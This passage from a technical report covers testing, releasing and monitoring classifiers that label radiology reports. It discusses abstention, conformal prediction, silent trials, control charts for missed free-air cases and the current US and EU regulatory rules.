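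Two tools can share errors if one was trained on the other's labels, as CheXbert was on the CheXpert labeler's. Suppose each tool is wrong on 10% of reports. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same report 1% of the time. If one reproduces the other's errors exactly, both are wrong on the same 10% of reports and they never disagree.

Language models from different companies may share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Voting helped slightly on the CT-RATE reports,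 however, so a hospital has to test whether it helps on its own labels.

### Passing uncertain reports to a person

A classifier that abstains more often usually makes fewer errors on the reports it classifies, but it leaves more for people to do. The best evidence on this tradeoff comes from American cancer registries. Five of them require a classifier to be 97% accurate on a standard test before they use it, according to *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* (De Angeli, Gao and colleagues, 2022).

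In this study, researchers trained networks on pathology reports from five registries and tested them on 441,732 reports from a sixth, chosen as one where scores had fallen sharply in earlier work. For each task, they set the lowest confidence threshold at which the answers kept were 97% accurate on validation reports. The table gives the share of reports kept at the sixth registry and the accuracy on those reports, in percent.

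| Task | Number of classes | One network, kept / accuracy | 1,000 networks, kept / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (such as benign or malignant) | 4 | 99.5 / 97.7 | 99.4 / 98.0 |
| Site | 70 | 90.6 / 96.1 | 92.2 / 96.2 |
| Subsite | 326 | 34.5 / 94.4 | 39.0 / 94.6 |
| Histology | 639 | 23.9 / 95.1 | 34.2 / 95.8 |

The threshold didn't fully carry over to the new registry, where the single network's error rate on subsite was 5.6%, almost twice the 3% allowed. De Angeli and colleagues suggest setting a higher target during validation, but a hospital without local labels wouldn't know how much higher to set it.

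Combining 1,000 networks let the classifier abstain on fewer reports, but registries don't have the computers to run that many. The researchers therefore trained one network to reproduce the combined probabilities. It abstained on 14,710 fewer histology reports than the ordinary network, which would save about 490 hours of reading at two minutes per report. The researchers also read some of the reports for which all 1,000 networks' predictions differed from the reference label. The reference label was wrong in every report they read, so a difference across all the networks can be a reason to check the label.

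A *deep abstaining classifier* learns during training when to abstain. It has an extra "abstain" output, and its developers adjust the penalty for using it. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) trained one on reports from Louisiana and Kentucky. When classifying histology in other reports from those states, it abstained on 39% and was 90.3% accurate on the rest, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary classifier on all reports. On reports from Utah and New Jersey, it abstained on 47% and was 87.9% accurate on the rest. Abstaining more often on the unfamiliar reports helped, but its error rate when it did answer was still higher, at 12.1% compared with 9.7%.

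The ordinary classifier was just as accurate as the abstaining one on the reports that the abstaining one kept, so the benefit came from identifying the difficult reports, not from classifying the others better. Many of the difficult reports discussed metastases, where the tumour on the slide may have spread from another organ.

A later version shows how an overall target can affect rare classes. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, set the target at 97% for 1.04 million reports. The classifier met it for histology by abstaining on 78.5% of the reports, and it answered all five of its tasks on only about 13%. The last column below is 100% minus the other two percentages.

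| Histology | Reports | Passed to a person | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, ductal | 193,345 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| Breast, mixed ductal and lobular | 9,258 | 94.1% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Lung, non-small cell | 8,695 | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Lung, all less common types | 24,655 | 96.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

Passing most rare cancers to a person is sensible, but the classifier mislabelled every mixed breast cancer it did not pass on. These errors are so few that they hardly affect the overall accuracy of 97.5%. A hospital should therefore count, for each label, how many true cases the classifier gets wrong without passing them on.

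Abstention can also fail on conditions absent from the training data. In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, an image classifier for two lung cancers flagged 78% of slides of other tumour types as uncertain. It confidently labelled the other 22% as one of the two lung cancers, although neither label could be right. No comparable figure is available for radiology reports.

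### Asking a language model several times

A prompted language model may not provide usable probabilities. A common substitute is to run it on the same report several times and count how often it gives the same answer. If it lists pneumothorax in seven of ten runs, its estimated confidence is 70%, and the hospital could send reports with estimates between 20% and 80% to a person.

This measures how consistent the model is, not how often it is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it, with average consistencies of roughly 85% and 78%. The comparison covered only 46 questions, so it is weak evidence of how common such errors are, but it shows that they occur.

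Using repeated sampling to estimate confidence can fail completely for an unseen condition. A model that keeps to a closed list of findings that omits free air returns the same empty list for a free-air report every time, so its estimated confidence would be 100%.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of possible labels that should include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a classifier that picks one label per report, it works as follows:

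1. Take n labelled reports that the developer didn't use for training, called calibration reports. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct label.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. This is the threshold.
3. For a new report, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

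With 99 calibration reports, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. In the earlier softmax example, the classifier gave a free-air report probabilities of 0.55 for pneumothorax, 0.33 for effusion and 0.12 for fracture, so the set would contain pneumothorax and effusion. The hospital could pass any report with more than one label in its set to a person. This rule would catch the free-air report, but only because the classifier happened to give two labels probabilities above 0.15.

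The guarantee requires the new report and the calibration reports to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This holds if they are all drawn at random from the same source. The new report's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, but a poor classifier will produce larger sets, which is why Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues distinguish this guarantee from an estimate of performance.

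**Rare labels.** The 90% applies to all reports together, so a method that always outputs "absent" for free air would easily meet it while missing every case. To make the 90% hold for free-air cases, the hospital has to calibrate on those cases alone.

That takes at least nine cases for a 90% guarantee. With nine, the threshold is at position 10 × 0.9 = 9, the highest score. With eight, it is at position 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight scores. Keeping the guarantee would then mean including free air in every report's set, so its inclusion would give no information. A 95% guarantee takes at least 19 cases, because 20 × 0.95 = 19, while 18 cases would again require a nineteenth score.

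Nine cases are enough to make the 90% guarantee meaningful, but it is an average over all the sets of nine cases that the hospital might have drawn. For 0.8^9, or 13%, of those sets, the method will include the label in fewer than 80% of future cases. One oddly worded case can also make the threshold too low to be useful. If the classifier gave "lucency beneath the diaphragm" a free-air probability of 0.001, every report with at least that probability, possibly most reports, will have free air in its set.

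The nine cases also have to be typical. If the hospital found them with a keyword search, the guarantee covers only cases that such a search finds.

Label shift, meaning a change in prevalence alone, can break the overall guarantee. Suppose a pneumonia classifier's prediction sets include the correct answer for 60% of positive reports and 93.3% of negative ones. Overall coverage is then 90% at a prevalence of 10%, but falls to 80% at a prevalence of 40%. Separate guarantees for positive and negative reports still hold, because label shift doesn't change how radiologists describe either kind. Weighting the calibration reports to match the local prevalence can restore the overall guarantee if the estimated prevalence is right.

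Neither repair works if the wording changes, and calibration can't help if the correct label isn't on the list. The example hospital sees about two free-air cases a week, so once it has added the label, it could collect nine cases in about five weeks and 19 in about ten, if its searches find every case. Until then, the phrase search has to stay in place, however confident the classifier is.

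## Deciding on release and monitoring afterwards

A hospital that has tested a classifier on stored reports can try it on live ones before anyone relies on it, then decide for each label whether to use the output. After release, monitoring quickly shows large changes in common labels. For a rare label, it can take months to notice a serious loss of sensitivity, even if reviewers find every missed case.

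### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the classifier labels live reports as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. Tikhomirov, Semmler, Prizant and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, note that this step has received less attention than algorithm development or formal clinical evaluation. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review found that teams vary hugely in how they run these trials and what they measure. The lead of Project CANAIRI told mivision, an Australian eye-care magazine, that silent trials should become mandatory. The project is writing guidance, but for now each hospital has to write its own protocol.

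A live trial can reveal faults that don't show up in tests on archived reports. The archive holds final reports, but the live feed may send a preliminary version first, cut off long reports, or deliver a correction as if it were a new report. Any of these could make a good classifier miss a finding. The hospital should therefore also count how many reports arrive, how many get labels and how long that takes.

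Suppose the example hospital runs a trial for three months, which gives it 12,500 reports and about 25 cases of free air. Before the start, it decides what its readers will read:

- every report that the classifier, the phrase search or a second language model marks for free air
- 50 marked reports for each other label
- 500 random reports without any marks

The readers don't see the classifier's output, and the hospital weights the results as it would for any enriched sample. Even if the classifier finds all 25 free-air cases, the 95% interval for recall extends down to 87%, so the hospital has to combine these cases with others from its archive. It should compare the two groups before combining them. If the classifier finds 90% of the archive cases but only 15 of the 25 live ones, something is probably wrong with the feed.

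A reader may also find free air that nobody has treated. The protocol should name the doctor for the reader to call, because only the classifier's output has to be kept from clinicians.

A silent trial can't show how staff respond to alerts. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, recommends evaluating how people work with an AI tool as well as the tool itself (interview in Hall, 2026, *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*). The hospital can do this by first releasing a label to a few users. A draft of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* counts this limited release as one form of local acceptance testing.

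### Deciding label by label

The hospital should set its thresholds before it sees the results, since a group that has seen a recall of 83% may decide that 80% was enough. The American College of Radiology draft also recommends agreeing on the measures in advance and keeping a product's developer out of the decision.

One way to set a threshold is to ask how many missed cases a year the hospital would accept. If there are N cases a year and the hospital accepts M misses, the classifier needs a recall of at least 1 − M/N. For free air, the example hospital might accept 5 misses among 100 cases if it relied on the classifier alone, which means a recall of 95%. If the phrase search were running as well, the hospital might accept 20 misses by the classifier, or a recall of 80%, because the search should catch most of them.

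To allow for chance, the lower end of the 95% interval has to reach the threshold. Even a classifier that never misses a case would need 73 positive test reports to meet the 95% requirement, which is almost nine months' worth of reports showing free air.

The hospital then chooses one of three outcomes for each label. *Use* means staff can act on the output directly. *Use with review* means a person checks every mark before anyone acts on it, and any existing search for the condition continues. *Do not use* means users don't see the label. Here are some invented results, treating the cases as a random sample for simplicity.

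| Label | Harm of a miss | Lower end needed: use / with review | Recall (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | moderate | 80% / 60% | 57 of 60: 95% (86–98%) | use |
| Free air | severe, within hours | 95% / 80% | 108 of 120: 90% (83–94%) | use with review |
| Fracture | moderate | 80% / 60% | 8 of 20: 40% (22–61%) | do not use |
| Rare lung disease | moderate, over months | 80% / 60% | 4 of 4: 100% (51–100%) | do not use until tested on more cases |

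The hospital also needs a limit on false alarms. If its reviewers can check 10 free-air marks a day, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is acceptable because it produces about seven a day.

Each decision covers one use of a label. An effusion label that is good enough for finding study patients may not be good enough for an alert, so the alert would need its own row. CheXpert's "No Finding" output also needs a row, because a report can receive it and still describe a dangerous condition that isn't in the label set.

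The decision also covers only the version the hospital tested, including its prompt and mapping table. If any of these changes, the hospital has to repeat the test.

### What each kind of monitoring can detect

Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement on AI tools, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). It recommends testing a tool's accuracy on the target population before introducing it and watching for drift in accuracy afterwards. Drift here means a gradual change in the reports or in the classifier's performance on them.

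Measuring accuracy requires expert labels, so hospitals also look for signals that don't need them. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) proposes tracking whether a tool's inputs and outputs stay stable over time and how far its predictions move from a baseline recorded at release. It also proposes using measures of uncertainty to help decide which cases people should review first.

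**The share of reports marked with each label** takes the least work to monitor. A control chart plots it every month against limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the baseline. The example hospital has about 4,170 reports a month. If 30% of them mention an effusion and the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, it marks about 1,246 a month. If sensitivity falls to 75%, it marks 996, far below the lower limit of about 1,157, which triggers an alarm in the first month.

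The same chart would not reveal a fall in sensitivity for free air. With a specificity of 95%, the classifier marks about 215 reports a month, almost all of them wrongly. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, it would mark about 214, which is well within the chart's limits of roughly 172 and 258.

To check whether the text of reports has changed since release, the hospital can train a small classifier to distinguish this month's report embeddings from those recorded at release. If it does no better than guessing on reports held out from its training, the embeddings have probably not changed much. If it does better, the embeddings have changed, but the deployed classifier's accuracy may not have. For example, a new report template could change the embeddings without causing any errors.

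Wei and colleagues' results contain a mismatch of this kind. The mix of findings differs so much between their Boston and MIDRC test reports that a drift test comparing the two would almost certainly have raised an alarm. Yet their Llama model had a higher micro F1 on the MIDRC reports than on the Boston ones, although micro F1 is a poor measure of performance on rare labels.

Drift tests can also miss real changes, especially for rare labels. At the example hospital, only about eight reports a month state free air, too few for new wording in them to set off an alarm.

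Running many tests causes false alarms too. If the hospital tests 14 labels every month at the usual 5% level, it should expect about eight false alarms a year even if nothing changes. With limits at three standard deviations, it should expect about one every two years.

The hospital can repeat the coverage audit on each month's reports and list any findings without a label that appeared that month but not in the past year. A clinician can read this list in a few minutes. The total share of reports with an unlisted finding is less useful, because it may be around 43% to begin with, as in the Boston data, and a new disease in 0.2% of reports would raise it to 43.2% at most.

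**Outputs that look normal.** An expert should regularly read a random sample of the reports in which the classifier found nothing. If there are 20,000 of these a year and the expert reads 100 a month without finding a serious miss all year, the rule of three puts the miss rate below 0.25%, which still allows up to 50 serious misses a year. This reading can reveal a common error that nobody thought to look for, but it is a slow way to find missed free air. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the expert would come across a missed free-air report only about every seven months, even if all of them ended up in this group.

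The hospital can rerun the classifier on a fixed set of stored reports every month and after every update. If the classifier found 54 of 60 free-air reports before an update and finds 42 afterwards, the hospital learns of the drop the same day. The stored reports never change, though, so this test can't detect a problem caused by new local wording.

### How long a control chart takes to notice

For free air, the hospital can plot the number of missed cases directly. It sees 100 cases a year, or 8.3 a month. The classifier misses about 0.8 of these at 90% sensitivity and 2.5 at 70%.

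If misses occur independently, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The upper limit is therefore

0.83 + 3 × √0.83 = 3.6

so the chart raises an alarm in any month with four or more misses. At the original sensitivity, the probability of this is about 1%, which means one false alarm in eight years. After the fall to 70%, it is

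1 − e^(−2.5) × (1 + 2.5 + 2.5²/2 + 2.5³/6) = 24%

The average wait for an alarm is 1/0.24, or about 4.1 months. By then the classifier has missed about ten cases, compared with three or four at the original sensitivity. There is also almost a 5% chance that no alarm comes within 11 months.

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart also uses the evidence from earlier months. Each month, the hospital adds that month's misses to a running total and subtracts 1.5, a value between the two monthly averages. If the total falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. If the total reaches 3, the hospital raises an alarm. The table compares this chart with three versions of the simple one.

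| Chart | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more misses in a month | 8 years | 4.1 months |
| Three or more misses in a month | 19 months | 2.2 months |
| Cumulative sum | 10 years | 3.6 months |
| Four or more misses in a month, if reviewers find only 80% of misses | 17 years | 7.0 months |

The cumulative sum does slightly better than the standard limit on both measures, but lowering the limit to three misses saves more time. A false alarm takes a few hours to check, while each month of delay means about 1.7 more missed cases of a dangerous condition. The example hospital should therefore prefer the lower limit for free air.

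The last row is probably closer to reality, because the hospital can only count the misses that another search finds. That row assumes the search finds 80% of the classifier's misses, the same share as for all cases. If the search and the classifier overlook the same wording, the search will find a smaller share and the delay will be longer. If the hospital had stopped the phrase search at release, it would have almost no misses to chart.

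The hospital also has to decide in advance what happens after an alarm. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* pairs alarms with escalating responses and an analysis of the cause, so that staff can tell a failing model from a fault in the data feed. At the example hospital, staff could first check whether complete reports are still reaching the classifier. They would then rerun the fixed test set and read the latest missed cases. If they can't explain the misses within a few days, a named person switches the label off. The phrase search continues, and staff search the reports from the months before the alarm for other missed cases.

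### When report labels monitor image AI

In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, manually comparing an image AI's results with radiology reports was a fairly common monitoring method. Ten participants were not monitoring their AI, often because their projects were still at an early stage.

Language models make this comparison possible on a much larger scale. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull, using 332,809 head CTs from 37 American radiology practices. The tool flagged 13,569 scans (4.1%). The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to extract data from the reports.

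The American College of Radiology offers this as a service called Assess-AI. Hospitals submit their imaging AI's results and de-identified reports, and a commercial language model extracts the findings from the reports. The college calls these findings "surrogate ground truth". According to its *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), the service covers 12 uses, including pneumothorax, pleural effusion and free air.

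The weakness of this approach is that monitoring leaves out any case the report classifier misses. Suppose 100 patients have free air, their radiologists report all 100 cases, and an image AI detects 80 of them. The next table shows what the hospital would conclude with different report classifiers.

| Cases the report classifier finds | Of these, detected by the image AI | Apparent sensitivity of the image AI | Misses that the monitoring shows |
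|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 |
| 70, a random selection | 56 | 80% | 14 |
| 70, mostly the obvious ones | 65 | 93% | 5 |
| None, because it has no label for free air | – | unknown | 0 |

The third row is the most misleading. A small amount of free air is hard to see on an X-ray, and a radiologist may describe it in vague terms that the report classifier doesn't recognise. The image AI and the report classifier therefore tend to miss the same patients. In this example, both miss 15 cases, which the hospital counts as correct negatives. Another 15 cases that the image AI detects count as false alarms because the report classifier missed them.

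In Hall's interview, Kottler proposes that radiologists read a sample of the cases where the image AI and the report labels agree as well as a sample where they disagree. This is the right design, because reading only the disagreements would never reveal a case that both had missed. But it doesn't help much with rare conditions. In the third row, the 15 shared misses would be among almost 49,900 reports that both tools treat as negative, and a random sample of 1,000 of these reports would contain 0.3 misses on average. Searching with a different method, such as a second language model with its own instructions, would find more of these misses.

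The report may also depend on AI. The image AI's result may influence a radiologist who has seen it, and some radiologists now start from an AI draft. If the draft leaves out free air and the radiologist doesn't notice, the finding will be missing from the report and from any monitoring based on it. This problem will matter even more for the report-drafting models that the American College of Radiology plans to add to Assess-AI. Drafting tools can also suddenly change the wording of a hospital's reports, so a hospital that introduces one should retest its report classifier.

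### What hospitals and vendors have to do

As of December 2026, much of the guidance on monitoring is voluntary, and many of the binding rules depend on whether a product counts as a medical device. Whether a report classifier counts depends mainly on its intended use. Software sold to alert doctors about individual patients is more likely to count than a labeler that researchers use to build a dataset.

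The American College of Radiology approved its practice parameter, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, at its 2026 annual meeting. The parameter's steps include local acceptance testing, an inventory of AI tools, monitoring for drift, and stop rules. It can apply to report classifiers, because the draft includes models that analyse the text of radiology reports and tools that aren't regulated as devices. It recommends extra oversight for unregulated tools, such as locally built models and large language models. It covers AI used in patient care, so a classifier used only for research probably falls outside it. The draft describes itself as an educational tool, not a set of inflexible rules.

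The college also announced an accreditation programme on December 1, 2026. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that it will start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027 and assess how each facility selects, tests and monitors its AI. It will cover regulated imaging AI and "certain AI applications" that aren't regulated as devices. These could include report classifiers, but the wording doesn't specify which applications are covered. An older recognition programme, ARCH-AI, has run since 2024. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* gives an early count of 22 member health systems with 965 facilities.

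The American College of Radiology's other services are for image AI. Assess-AI uses report labels to check image tools but doesn't check the program that produces those labels. The college's catalogue of commercial AI products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes an online calculator that predicts a product's errors from the disease prevalence at a hospital. A hospital can do the same calculation for a report classifier with the precision formula.

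The FDA requires vendors of regulated imaging AI to supply instructions for use, which include the product's performance in tests before clearance. After release, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices. Reporting depends on someone noticing the problem and connecting it with the software. That may never happen when a classifier misses free air without any warning, so a hospital shouldn't treat an absence of incident reports as evidence that a label works. These requirements don't apply if the classifier isn't a medical device.

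The European Union has postponed the extra obligations its AI Act sets for "high-risk" systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the European Parliament, the obligations now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment and education among the fields for stand-alone systems.

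Medical devices belong to the second group, so the August 2028 date applies to most clinical AI. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that this could still change, because the European Commission has proposed making the medical device rules the main framework for such products. The high-risk obligations would apply to a report classifier only if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment before sale, or if its use is on the stand-alone list. Until August 2028, existing medical device law still applies to classifiers that count as devices.
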